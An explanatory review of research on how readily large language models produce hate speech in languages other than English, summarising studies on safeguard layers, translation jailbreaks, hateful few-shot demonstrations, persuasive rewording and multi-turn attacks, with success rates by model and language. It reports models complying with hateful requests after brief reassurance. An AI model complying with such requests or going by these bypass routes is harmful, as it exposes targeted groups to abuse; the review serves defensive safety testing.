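# Hate speech from large language models in languages other than English: how easily it is obtained and how to prevent it

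## What hate speech, jailbreaks and safeguards are

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. A model that can draft a letter can also draft hate speech, which is expression that attacks or demeans people because of a protected characteristic such as ethnicity, religion, gender or disability. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are measures inside or around the model meant to stop harmful output. Most of that work has gone into English. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that models become less safe in other languages.

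### Where hate speech begins and ends

The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* gives a working definition of hate speech as any communication "in speech, writing or behaviour" that attacks a person or group, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of their religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent, gender or another identity factor. According to the same page, international human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech.

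Meta's *Hateful conduct*, the policy for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, uses a fixed list of protected characteristics and has more exceptions. It covers direct attacks on people, but not on concepts or institutions. The list includes caste and serious disease, and it includes age only in combination with another characteristic. Meta permits posts that argue for keeping one sex out of military, police or teaching jobs, which could well be "discriminatory language" in the United Nations' sense. The policy also changes over time. Meta's change log shows an older rule against statements that a protected group does not exist, which is no longer on the current list. A team that borrows a platform's definition should therefore note the date of its copy.

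Researchers tend to prefer shorter definitions of hate speech. *HATECHECK* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members for belonging to it. Its list of protected characteristics includes pregnancy and familial status but not caste, which a team working in Tamil would surely want to add. Translating a list of English insults is not enough either, because some insults are ordinary words that an outsider would not recognise as insulting. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a common fruit whose name is used in South-East Asia to insult people of Asian descent who seem to have adopted Western ways.

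Toxicity is a broader label than hate speech and covers rude, abusive or offensive text whether or not it targets a protected group. "The referee was a useless clown" is toxic but not hate speech. A polite paragraph arguing that landlords should turn away people of a certain faith is hate speech, though a classifier that looks for rudeness may well miss it. The distinction matters when reading results because Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 43 studies in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, found that toxicity was the most common concern in this research. One definition they cite even includes body shaming and sensitive talk about politics and military conflict. Names and definitions vary so much between studies that merging their datasets is difficult, and a drop in "toxicity" does not by itself show that a model writes less hate speech.

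Some text contains hateful words but does no harm. A newspaper may quote a politician's slur to report it. A campaigner may repeat a hateful claim to rebut it, which researchers call counter-speech. Members of a group may reclaim an old insult by using it among themselves with affection or pride. Meta allows all of these uses when the speaker's intention is clear, and may remove them when it is not.

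Software has had trouble telling hate speech from harmless text. Röttger and colleagues interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate, then wrote 3,728 short English test cases. Eighteen of their 29 tests cover kinds of hate, and the other eleven cover harmless text that resembles it. Perspective, a commercial classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, flagged 98.6% of openly dehumanising statements. But it correctly passed only 15.6% of the sentences that quoted hate in order to condemn it, and 28.4% of the reclaimed slurs. SiftNinja, a rival product, passed 79.8% of those condemnations, mostly because it flagged little text of any kind, including only one in ten of the dehumanising statements. These scores are now dated, but a team still has to count over-refusal, the refusal or blocking of harmless text, alongside the hate that gets through.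 Röttger and colleagues left humour out of their tests because neither their interviews nor the literature agreed on when a joke is hateful, but a team building for real users cannot leave it out so easily.

### The layers of a chatbot

Four stages of work stand between raw text and the answer on a user's screen.

The developer first pretrains the model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, where English is the most common language. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) put English at 49.6% of websites in April 2026, against 6.0% for Spanish. Common Crawl, an organisation whose free archive of web pages many developers use, acknowledges that its data has always been biased towards English. At this stage the developer can remove hateful pages, so that the model has less hate speech to imitate. But pretraining does not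 teach a model to decline requests, and a model with no further training will tend to continue whatever text it receives, including hateful text.

The next safeguard is safety training, in which the developer trains the model on examples of harmful requests and suitable refusals, or on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Its effects are built into the model, so they carry over to every product that uses it. Safety training can stop a direct request that resembles the training examples. The model can still write hate speech but is less likely to, and how far this effect extends depends on the examples. Many developers appear to have included few examples in languages other than English. Yong and colleagues looked at top-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote on answers. Of the 24 models that came with a technical report, 20 supported many languages,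 but only five reports described safety training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad output) in more than one language. The other developers may have done such work without reporting it.

The third layer belongs to the operator, the company or public body that puts the model into a product. Operators write instructions, often called a system prompt, which the model receives before each user's message. A library might instruct its assistant to discuss only the library's services and to explain offensive words in old books without using them freely. Such instructions are easy to write and change, but they are more text for the model to take into account, so a determined user can sometimes get the model to disregard them. They also cannot supply knowledge the model lacks. If a model has never learned that a certain Amharic word is demeaning, an English sentence telling it to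 respect all ethnic groups will not keep the word out of its answers.

As the last layer of protection, many operators use a filter called a guard model, a separate classifier that labels requests, answers or both as safe or unsafe. A filter on requests can block an obvious attempt to get hate speech before it reaches the chatbot, but it will miss a harmless question that happens to draw a hateful answer. A filter on answers can catch that answer however the user got it, provided the classifier recognises hate speech in that language. This is a significant condition because, according to Krasnodębska and colleagues, guard models such as Llama Guard have learned mostly from English data that reflects Western norms.

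The four layers are independent chances to catch a hateful sentence only as far as their weaknesses differ. If the safety training and the guard model both rely on English examples, both may miss a hateful sentence in Tamil for the same reason.

### Seeking hate speech and stumbling on it

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should stop. *MULBERE* (Dunca, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes jailbreaks as specific prompts that cause a model to assist with harmful requests. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, repeat a common division of jailbreaks into three strategies: changing the setting, so that the request seems to belong to a fiction or a role; changing the apparent task, so that the harmful text looks like a by-product; and challenging the rules themselves.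 Attackers often combine these strategies. They can also spread a request over several messages that each look harmless alone, which makes the request harder for a filter to detect if it checks one message at a time.

So far, this section has assumed a user who wants hate speech, has time, will try again after a refusal, and may share methods that work. A model can also produce hate speech for someone who doesn't want it. For example, a user might ask in Amharic for a joke about a neighbouring region, or a summary of the comments under a news story, and the model might add a sweeping insult about an ethnic group. This user has not attacked the model and may belong to the insulted group.

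A team has to test for these two situations separately. It can use ordinary requests to measure how often the model produces hateful text unprompted, and deliberate attempts to measure how much effort it takes to obtain such text. Even a small rate in response to ordinary requests affects many people if the product is widely used. The remedies can also conflict, because a filter strict enough to frustrate a persistent attacker may block a student's question about a massacre in her own country's history.

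### Resource levels

Researchers call the languages with the least digital material low-resource. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) sorted nearly 2,500 languages into six classes by how much unlabelled and labelled text each has. It measured unlabelled text by the number of Wikipedia pages, and labelled text, which people have annotated for some task, by the number of datasets in two large catalogues.

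| Class | Nickname | What exists | Languages | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Virtually nothing | 2,191 | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Some text, almost no labelled data | 222 | Fijian, Bhojpuri |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | A small set of labelled data | 19 | Zulu, Amharic, Irish |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | A strong web presence, too little labelled data | 28 | Afrikaans, Indonesian, Hebrew |
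| 4 | The Underdogs | Much text, less labelled data than class 5 | 18 | Russian, Korean, Dutch |
| 5 | The Winners | Plenty of both | 7 | English, Spanish, Japanese |

A low-resource language can have many speakers. Joshi and colleagues compare two national languages, one with 29 million native speakers and 2 million Wikipedia articles, the other with 18 million speakers and 5,500 articles. Safety research shows a similar imbalance. In the review by Krasnodębska and colleagues, 89.7% of the multilingual safety datasets included at least one class 5 language, and 28.2% included one from class 2. In the survey by Yong and colleagues, Afrikaans, a class 3 language, appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages.

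A second measure is a language's share of the Common Crawl archive. Some studies call a language low-resource if its share is below 0.1%, and Marx and Dunaiski follow them. They give Afrikaans 0.0095% and isiXhosa, another official language of South Africa, 0.0007%. Common Crawl's *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025) lists Japanese at 5.2% of one 2025 crawl, Thai at 0.38% and Icelandic at 0.04%. Icelandic and isiXhosa are therefore both low-resource by this measure, although Icelandic's share is nearly sixty times that of isiXhosa.

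Different measures of a language's resources sometimes rank languages differently. Kiswahili has the same Common Crawl share as Afrikaans, but Joshi and colleagues put it one class lower, with Amharic. Before applying a study's result for "low-resource languages" to another language, it helps to check which languages the study covered.

### Mixed languages and borrowed scripts

Such counts also depend on the software that identifies each page's language. Common Crawl uses a detector that can recognize 160 languages and assign up to three to a page. Everyday writing is often harder to classify by language.

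Code-mixing means using two or more languages in one utterance, as many bilingual speakers do. A Tamil speaker may well write "நாளைக்கு meeting இருக்கு" ("there is a meeting tomorrow"), with the English noun in a Tamil sentence. Transliteration means writing a language in a script other than its usual one. The Amharic greeting ሰላም becomes "selam" in Latin letters, which many people find quicker to type on a phone.

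People often mix languages and use Latin letters in the same sentence. The Tamil for "there is a meeting tomorrow" can appear as "naalaikku meeting irukku" or "nalaiku meeting iruku", since informal romanised Tamil has no fixed spelling. The English word can also be written in Tamil letters, as in "நாளைக்கு மீட்டிங் இருக்கு". A Tamil reader recognises the same harmless sentence in every version, but a classifier trained on only one of them may treat the others as unfamiliar text. It may miss hate speech for the same reason.

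### The task for a team

Before a team releases a model in Tamil or Amharic, it must show that the model does not readily write hate speech in that language. To judge how readily it does so, the team can measure how often hateful sentences appear in ordinary use and how much effort it takes to get one on purpose, though no test can prove that the model will never produce one. The team must test in the scripts and mixtures of languages that its users type, with a definition of hate speech that names the groups people in that society attack. It must also test the complete product, including its instructions and filters, because that is what people will use.

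## How readily models write hate speech when asked

How often a model writes hate speech depends on both the task and the language. Hu, Hee and colleagues (2025), in *Toxicity Red-Teaming*, gave GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, 1,871 hateful statements in Tamil. The model wrote hateful text in 0.37% of cases when asked to reply to the statements, but in 44.95% when asked to turn them into social media posts. In English, the rate for the social media task was 1.52%.

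A team would have missed the model's hate speech in Tamil posts if it had tested only replies, or had tested posts only in English.

### Three tasks in five languages

Hu and colleagues designed their test set, SGToxicGuard, for Singapore, where people use English, Chinese, Malay, Tamil and Singlish, an informal local variety of English. They took hateful sentences from HATECHECK, the English test cases by Röttger and colleagues, and from SGHateCheck, a later set for Singapore's other languages. They gave these sentences to language models and examined the responses, rather than using the sentences to test classifiers.

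In the reply task, the model reads a hateful remark in a dialogue and writes the other person's answer. A safe answer objects to the remark or declines to respond. In the completion task, the model sees a hateful sentence with the target missing and either picks a social group from a list to fill the gap or answers "I am not sure". Hu and colleagues count any choice of a vulnerable group as biased. In the rewriting task, the model must write an engaging post with the same message as a hateful sentence. The reply and rewriting tasks use from 1,581 sentences (in Malay) to 2,563 (in English), and the completion task uses 121 to 182.

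The six models all date from 2024. Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o mini are general-purpose models, while SeaLLM and SEA-LION are adapted for South-East Asian languages. Anyone can download and run all of them except GPT-4o mini. Hu and colleagues ran every test three times and averaged the results. GPT-4o mini was also the LLM judge, the model that labels the answers, so it labelled its own replies and posts too. Its labels agreed with human judgement on 93.25% of a sample of 400 items.

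The table shows the results in English and Tamil for prompts without worked examples. The figures are percentages of hateful answers or, for the completion task, of biased choices.

| Model | Reply, English | Reply, Tamil | Completion, English | Completion, Tamil | Rewriting, English | Rewriting, Tamil |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.00 | 0.37 | 2.96 | 72.79 | 1.52 | 44.95 |
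| Llama-3.1 | 0.35 | 3.96 | 26.90 | 50.34 | 33.20 | 57.03 |
| Mistral | 0.22 | 7.86 | 18.42 | 93.20 | 11.86 | 60.13 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 11.56 | 0.12 | 36.24 |
| SeaLLM | 2.89 | 14.64 | 32.63 | 40.82 | 9.44 | 36.45 |
| SEA-LION | 0.31 | 0.11 | 18.47 | 65.99 | 10.22 | 33.78 |

All six models wrote hateful posts more often than hateful replies, in both languages. This is probably because a model asked to reply to a racist remark can do so by disagreeing with it, whereas a faithful rewrite of the remark is itself hate speech. A model asked for a rewrite can avoid hate speech only by refusing or changing the message, which means not doing what the user asked.

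On the rewriting task, the six models gave hateful responses an average of about 11% of the time in English, 35% in Malay, 36% in Chinese, 43% in Singlish and 45% in Tamil. The Singlish rate was far higher than the English rate even though the two share much of their vocabulary. Qwen2.5 wrote hateful posts for only 0.12% of the standard English sentences, compared with 36.34% of the Singlish ones. Safeguards that work in standard English may therefore fail in an informal variety of the same language.

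The amount of digital text in a language is a poor guide to how safe a particular model will be in it. Chinese has far more than Malay or Tamil, but Llama-3.1 wrote hateful posts for 75.33% of the Chinese sentences, compared with 33.2% of the English ones. No other model had so high a rate in any language on this task without examples in the prompt. Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had a rate of 4.62% in Chinese. Alibaba may have done more safety training in Chinese than Meta did.

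Some of the gap between English and the other languages could come from the groups named in the sentences. The English sentences seem to come from HATECHECK itself, and the others from its Singaporean version, which names local targets such as foreign workers. But the four other languages share the same list of groups, and Qwen2.5's rate still varied from 4.62% in Chinese to about 36% in Singlish and Tamil, so the language matters too.

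A model can respond to the same remark in opposite ways in different languages. In an example from Hu and colleagues, Mistral objected to a hostile remark about women in English, Singlish and Chinese, but agreed with it in Malay and Tamil.

The completion results need more caution. GPT-4o mini chose a vulnerable group for 72.79% of the Tamil sentences, most often gay people, transgender people or women. In English it did so for only 2.96%, but the other 97.04% of its answers were "invalid", meaning that it chose nothing from the list, and Hu and colleagues count these as neutral. Mistral almost always chose an ethnic group outside English. The list began with ethnic groups, so a tendency to pick early options may have inflated its score. That cannot be the whole explanation, because when the list contained only ethnic groups, Mistral chose Chinese people in some languages and Indian people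 in others. Teams using such a task should shuffle the options. The task can help to show which groups a model associates with hostile statements, but choosing from a list is quite different from writing hate speech.

### Adding hateful examples

Users can also put examples of the answers they want into a prompt, and language models tend to follow the pattern. Hu and colleagues repeated the reply and rewriting tasks with two examples in the prompt, each pairing a request with a hateful answer. SEA-LION had looked like one of the safest models in the original reply task, but with the examples its share of hateful replies rose from 0.93% to 61.52% in Chinese and from 0.11% to 58.42% in Tamil. In English it rose only from 0.31% to 8.78%.

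Two demonstrations hardly changed GPT-4o mini's replies, and its Tamil rate rose only to 0.53%. With five, the rate reached 34.90% in Tamil and 52.05% in Chinese, compared with 2.58% in English.

Demonstrations sometimes made a model safer. In the rewriting task, two demonstrations reduced GPT-4o mini's rate from 32.20% to 0.39% in Singlish and from 15.02% to zero in Chinese. SEA-LION's rate in Tamil fell from 33.78% to 19.03%. Perhaps the openly hateful examples made the purpose of the request easier to recognise, though this did not help GPT-4o mini much in Tamil, where it still wrote hateful posts for 42.81% of the sentences.

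Some of the other changes are hard to explain in terms of safety. Llama-3.1's rate for English posts was 33.20% with no demonstrations, 1.01% with one, 50.89% with two and 0.98% with three. SEA-LION's rate for Chinese replies fell from 61.52% with two demonstrations to zero with three, then rose to 80.92% with five. Hu and colleagues see no substantially different pattern at these other numbers of demonstrations, but jumps this large suggest a problem with how the prompts were formatted or the answers processed. SEA-LION's large increases appear in several settings and languages, which makes them more convincing than any single figure. It makes sense to test several numbers of demonstrations and to read some of the answers whenever a rate suddenly drops to zero.

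The two regional models, SeaLLM and SEA-LION, were not consistently safer in the region's languages. SeaLLM had the highest rate of hateful replies in Tamil, at 14.64%, and the highest rate of hateful posts in Singlish, at 59.59%. SEA-LION had the lowest rate of hateful posts in Tamil but was by far the most susceptible to hateful demonstrations in the reply task.

### Asking for hate about a particular group

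SGToxicGuard supplies the hateful message and tests what the model does with it. In *Large Language Models as Detectors or Instigators of Hate Speech*, Ibrahim, Mulford and Batista-Navarro (2025) instead asked models to write plausible hate speech about people with particular social identities in Ethiopia, where online hostility between ethnic groups is a serious problem. Four of the five models were small open ones that malicious users can easily run (Llama 3-8B, Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-7B and Qwen-1.8B). The fifth was GPT-4o, OpenAI's larger commercial model, with its default safety settings.

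Two annotators with experience in hate speech research recorded whether each model wrote hate speech, whether it first needed reassurance, and whether the text fitted the requested profile. All five models wrote text that met the annotators' definition of hate speech. Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen did so immediately and added an unrequested explanation of how their text met the request. GPT-4o and Llama 3 did not comply at first, so their safeguards had evidently detected a problem, but both complied after brief reassurance about the purpose of the request.

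The prompts and published answers in this experiment were in English, although the paper's title refers to Ethiopian languages. The experiment therefore shows that the models protected Ethiopian groups poorly, but not whether they are less safe in Amharic, Afaan Oromo or Tigrigna. Ibrahim and colleagues leave prompts in those languages for future work. The result still matters to a team in Ethiopia because someone could easily translate the English text or post it as it is. A model may also refuse hateful requests about groups that feature often in American debates but accept the same requests about an ethnic group its developers never considered.

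The evidence is also thin because Ibrahim and colleagues report only a yes or no for each model, without the number of attempts, so nobody can calculate a hateful response rate. They print one answer per model. Llama 3's is abusive but mentions no Ethiopian group, although the annotators recorded that it fitted the context. It would be more useful to know how many of a hundred such requests each model accepted, and how many of those produced hate that an Ethiopian reader would find convincing.

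### Hateful replies in English

Models can also write hate speech in English without any request for it. *Decoding Hate* (Piot and Parapar, 2025) sent more than 26,000 hateful English sentences to seven models from 2023 and 2024, without telling the models what to do with them. The sentences came from CONAN, whose hate is often less explicit, and the Dynamically Generated Hate Speech Dataset, which contains more slurs and insults. An automatic classifier labelled the models' answers as hateful or not.

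The open models did much worse than the commercial ones on the CONAN sentences. The classifier labelled 68.17% of Llama 2's answers as hateful, 59.30% of Mistral's and 50.01% of Llama 3's, compared with 4.88% of GPT-4's and 4.95% of those from Google's Gemini Pro. On the other collection, which has more slurs, the rate was 2.70% for GPT-4 and 21.40% for Gemini Pro. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the results are out of date.

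Because the classifier makes mistakes, Piot and Parapar also had people label 1,600 answers to 100 sentences from each collection. They chose only sentences that, according to the classifier, had drawn a hateful answer from at least one model, so this sample overstates how common hate was. The annotators still found no hateful answers from GPT-4, which mostly wrote counter-speech. The classifier may have mistaken some of that counter-speech for hate. For Llama 3, the annotators labelled 55% of the answers to the CONAN sentences as hateful and 61% of those to the other collection, so classifier error alone does not explain its high rates.

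These results are hard to reconcile with those from Singapore. In SGToxicGuard's reply task, only 0.35% of Llama-3.1's English answers and 0.22% of a later Mistral version's were hateful. The newer versions may be safer, and the two teams labelled the answers differently, but the prompts probably matter too. Hu and colleagues told the model to write one side of a dialogue, whereas Piot and Parapar gave it a sentence on its own, which an open model might continue in the same tone. When Piot and Parapar added an instruction against hate speech, Llama 2's rate on CONAN fell from 68.17% to 0.56%. A model on its own can therefore produce hate speech at a very different rate from a finished product that uses it.

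Piot and Parapar also rewrote 100 of the CONAN sentences in polite language while keeping their hateful meaning. Annotators labelled 26% of Llama 2's answers to the polite versions as hateful, 4% of GPT-4's and 6% of Gemini's. For the original 100 sentences, the classifier had labelled 57% of Llama 2's answers as hateful. Politeness seems to have reduced hateful replies, but the size of the reduction is uncertain because people labelled only the answers to the polite versions. The classifier recognised 75% of the original sentences as hateful but only 17% of the polite ones.

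### Hate speech compared with other harms

None of these experiments shows whether hate speech is easier to obtain than other harmful text, such as instructions for fraud. *IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta and colleagues, 2026) compared ten categories of harm in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi. Mondal and colleagues took 300 harmful English questions from an earlier dataset, thirty in each category, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 rewrite each one in six persuasive styles, such as appealing to authority or giving the request a harmless-sounding purpose. They then used Google Translate to translate the resulting 1,800 prompts into the four languages, making 7,200 in total.

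The prompts were sent to five open models. Qwen3-8B, Gemma3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B are general-purpose models, Sarvam-M comes from the Indian company Sarvam AI, and Llama-3-Nanda-10B-Chat is adapted for Hindi. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each answer from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance with the harmful request). An attack counted as successful if the answer scored 4 or 5, and the attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeeded.

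| Language | Hate speech | Next lowest category | Highest category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bengali | 47.22% | Financial advice, 54.22% | Government decision-making, 76.44% |
| Hindi | 49.44% | Financial advice, 57.45% | Government decision-making, 81.78% |
| Marathi | 50.00% | Fraud, 56.00% | Political lobbying, 76.44% |
| Punjabi | 38.67% | Fraud, 48.11% | Political lobbying, 67.78% |

Hate speech had the lowest success rate of the ten categories in every language, but close to half of the attempts still succeeded in three languages. The Punjabi figure may be slightly too low, because the five models' separate results average about 41.6%.

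Mondal and colleagues suggest that models resist hate speech better because it has a clearer meaning and developers have well-established guidelines for toxicity. This is plausible, but tailored financial advice and campaign material, two of the other categories, often look like ordinary work, so a model has less reason to refuse them. Malware and physical harm are a better comparison because developers surely try to prevent both, and attempts to obtain them succeeded in between 61% and 80% of cases. The order of the categories also varied between models. Llama-3.1, for example, gave prohibited financial advice less often (49.31%) than it wrote hate speech (55.56%).

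Averaged over the four languages, the attack success rate for hate speech was 61.25% for Qwen3, 51.67% for Gemma3, 41.12% for Sarvam-M and 26.11% for Nanda. The two Indian models, Sarvam-M and Nanda, resisted attacks more often than the general-purpose ones, unlike SeaLLM and SEA-LION in Singapore, which had mixed results. Nanda's rate varied widely by language, from 51.67% in Hindi to 11.11% in Punjabi and 10.56% in Bengali.

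A low rate of harmful answers can mean that a model writes a language badly, not that it is safe. Mondal and colleagues tested this with Punjabi prompts about illegal activity. When they instructed a model to answer in English, its attack success rate rose from 68.89% to 82.22%, so its poor Punjabi may have made it look safer than it was. Poor language ability does not fully explain Nanda's results, because Nanda clearly refused or safely redirected 59.53% of all the Bengali prompts. A team should still check whether the answers in its own language make sense before it treats a low rate as evidence of safety.

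The difference between English and the Indian languages was surprisingly small. Across three of the five models, the hate speech results average about 52% in English, 53% in Punjabi, 54% in Hindi, 58% in Marathi and 60% in Bengali. It is safer to leave out the other two, Sarvam-M and Nanda, because their published English percentages cannot come from thirty questions per style, as the other percentages do. With them included, the English average is about 40%.

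Persuasive wording seems to have removed much of the safety advantage that English usually has. When asked plain questions across all ten categories, Llama-3.1 had an attack success rate of 27% in English and above 60% in Marathi and Punjabi. With persuasive wording, the rate was about 67% in English, 71% in Marathi and 65% in Punjabi. Llama-3.1's English safeguards apparently worked much better against direct requests than against users who gave a reason.

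The newest models in these four studies date from 2025, so none of the rates applies directly to a model released in 2026. Mondal and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini and a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, but only with questions about physical harm, and about 46% of the attempts succeeded against each. A team that uses a newer or larger model will have to measure how often that model writes hate speech, with more than one kind of task.

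## What changing the language adds to an attack

In 2023, a user could often get a harmful answer from GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, by putting a refused request through a translation website. Against the large commercial models of 2024 and 2025, translation alone rarely succeeds. It still often succeeds against small open models, and it can strengthen or weaken other kinds of attack. Most experiments mix hate speech with other harms, such as fraud, weapons and disinformation, so they report attack success rates rather than hateful response rates. A team can use these results to choose which changes of language to include in a test, but not to estimate how often its own model will write hate speech.

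### The findings of 2023

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiJail, a test set of 315 harmful English prompts that native speakers translated into nine languages. Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese each make up more than 1% of Common Crawl, and Arabic, Korean and Thai each make up 0.1% to 1%. Bengali, Swahili and Javanese are the low-resource languages. Deng and colleagues sent the prompts to GPT-4 and to GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. They machine-translated the answers into English and had GPT-4 label each one as safe, unsafe or invalid, meaning unrelated or incoherent.

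In English, fewer than 1% of answers from either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 were unsafe. GPT-3.5's rate rose to 4.34% in high-resource languages, 11.32% in medium-resource languages and 14.92% in low-resource languages. GPT-4's rates were 3.60%, 4.13% and 10.16%. In Bengali, which has hundreds of millions of speakers, the rates were 28.25% for GPT-3.5 and 12.70% for GPT-4. An attacker who tried every language would have obtained at least one unsafe answer for 44.76% of the prompts on GPT-3.5 and 27.30% on GPT-4. The attacker would not have needed to speak any of these languages, because machine-translated prompts drew slightly more unsafe answers from GPT-3.5 than human-translated ones did (11.15% compared with 10.19%).

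Deng and colleagues then added an English jailbreak instruction that was popular on a public website. It raised GPT-3.5's rate in English from 0.63% to 72.06%, and GPT-4's from 0.95% to 28.25%. With the same instruction and a request in another language, the average rates were 80.92% for GPT-3.5 and 40.71% for GPT-4. Most of the increase therefore came from the instruction, and changing the language added roughly nine percentage points for GPT-3.5 and twelve for GPT-4. When Deng and colleagues translated the instruction as well, GPT-3.5's average rate fell to 58.66%, with the largest drop in the low-resource languages. The model probably understood less of the translated instruction.

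In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated requests from AdvBench, a set of 520 blunt, harmful instructions in English. GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of the English originals but with nearly half of the versions in Zulu or Scots Gaelic. An attacker who could choose among several low-resource languages succeeded about 79% of the time. The success rate for any single high-resource or medium-resource language was no more than 15%.

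That 79% is far above the 22.86% that Deng and colleagues measured on GPT-4 for an attacker who could choose among three low-resource languages. The two studies used different languages and different requests. Most of the requests in MultiJail, Deng and colleagues' test set, are the opening lines of people's attempts to provoke a chatbot. So even in 2023, the effect of translation depended heavily on the test set.

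### Translation alone on newer models

Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, sent the AdvBench requests in ten languages to six models from 2024 and 2025. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to at most 0.77% of the requests in any language, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to at most 1.54%. Translation alone therefore rarely produced unsafe answers from the two commercial models, even in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. The comparison with 2023 is not exact, because the ten languages did not include Zulu or Scots Gaelic.

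Small open models were much more vulnerable to translated requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 1.73% of the requests in English and 51.92% in Bengali. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 0.58% in English and 51.15% in Telugu. The larger Llama-3.1-70B still gave unsafe answers to 35.19% of the requests in Telugu. A team that adapts an open model for its own language therefore has to treat plain translation as a risk, even if commercial chatbots resist it.

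Atil and colleagues also used HarmBench, a set of 200 requests to which most of the models gave unsafe responses more often. Across the ten languages, GPT-4o responded unsafely to between 3% and 8% of the requests, and Claude Sonnet 4 to between 1.5% and 6%. Claude Sonnet 4's rate was highest in English and Swahili, so English is not the safest language for every model. Averaged over the models, requests for harassment and bullying succeeded less often than requests about cybercrime or misinformation. This fits Mondal and colleagues' finding that hate speech was the hardest kind of harm to obtain in four Indian languages, although HarmBench has only 19 requests for harassment.

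Marx and Dunaiski came to a similar conclusion about commercial models in May 2026. They used Google Translate to put MultiJail's English prompts into Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. Poor translations could make a model look safe, so they translated each prompt back into English and compared it with the original on three similarity measures. They kept only prompts that scored well above average on all three, which left 47.

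They sent these prompts to seven models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, two versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, xAI's Grok-3-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to more than 10% of the prompts in any language, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. Every model had its lowest rate in English, but the differences between languages were small enough to be chance. With 47 prompts, a single answer changes a rate by about two percentage points. Language had a clearer effect on how often the models wrote nonsense or something unrelated to the prompt.

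Safeguards against plain translation have improved less since 2023 than Marx and Dunaiski infer. They base their inference of a large improvement on a harmful response rate of 83.49% in Kiswahili, which they say Deng and colleagues found that year. Translation alone cannot have produced that rate. On MultiJail, GPT-3.5's average for the three low-resource languages was 14.92%, and its rate in Bengali was 28.25%, so its rate in Kiswahili was at most about 16.5%. The 83.49% probably comes from the prompts with the added jailbreak instruction.

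*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, July 2026) appears to contradict all this. It tested 385 AdvBench requests, in English and machine-translated into 17 other languages, on three open models with seven or eight billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya Expanse, a multilingual model from Cohere. For Llama, the attack success rate rose from about 8% in high-resource languages to 98% in Scottish Gaelic and 100% in Yoruba. The average over the five languages with the fewest resources was close to 80% for Llama, about 55% for Qwen and about 35% for Aya.

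Small models account for much of this, but so does the scoring. Ifebi and colleagues counted every answer that was not a refusal as a success. They removed answers that were very short, garbled or in the wrong language, but kept fluent answers that missed the point of the request. Atil and colleagues counted only answers that their LLM judge labelled unsafe. Both teams tested the same Qwen model in Swahili with requests from the same source, but Ifebi and colleagues reported a success rate of 96% and Atil and colleagues reported 36.15%. The translations may have differed too, but many of the extra successes were probably confused answers, which are useless to someone who wants hateful text in Swahili. A team should therefore not treat the higher figure as a measure of how much harmful text a user could obtain.

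### Attacks spread over a conversation

Marx and Dunaiski also tested attacks in which the user approaches the harmful goal gradually, over several messages. They started with 537 English conversations in which people had jailbroken a model, and kept the 55 that had the best machine translations. In one version, a program sent the messages to all seven models in a fixed order. In the other, native speakers corrected the opening message and then continued the conversation themselves for up to ten messages, adapting to the model's answers. The table gives the percentage of conversations that ended in harmful output.

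| Language | Fixed messages | Human testers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 72.73 | 88.05 |
| Afrikaans | 69.35 | 89.39 |
| Kiswahili | 62.34 | 63.33 |
| isiZulu | 49.09 | 61.74 |
| isiXhosa | 45.71 | 58.02 |

The attacks succeeded in 59.84% of the fixed conversations and 75.82% of the human ones. Even Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most resistant model in English with fixed messages, gave harmful output in 52.7% of those conversations. Single requests had almost always failed against the same models, so spreading an attack over several messages made far more difference than changing the language. English had the highest success rate in the fixed version and was within about a percentage point of the highest in the human one. A team that tests only single messages would miss most of this weakness, whether it tests in English or in its own language.

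The English rates may be somewhat inflated because all the conversations had already worked in English against other models, and none had been selected for working in isiXhosa. The models also gave more unrelated or meaningless answers in isiXhosa and isiZulu, so the lower rates in those languages do not show that the safeguards were stronger.

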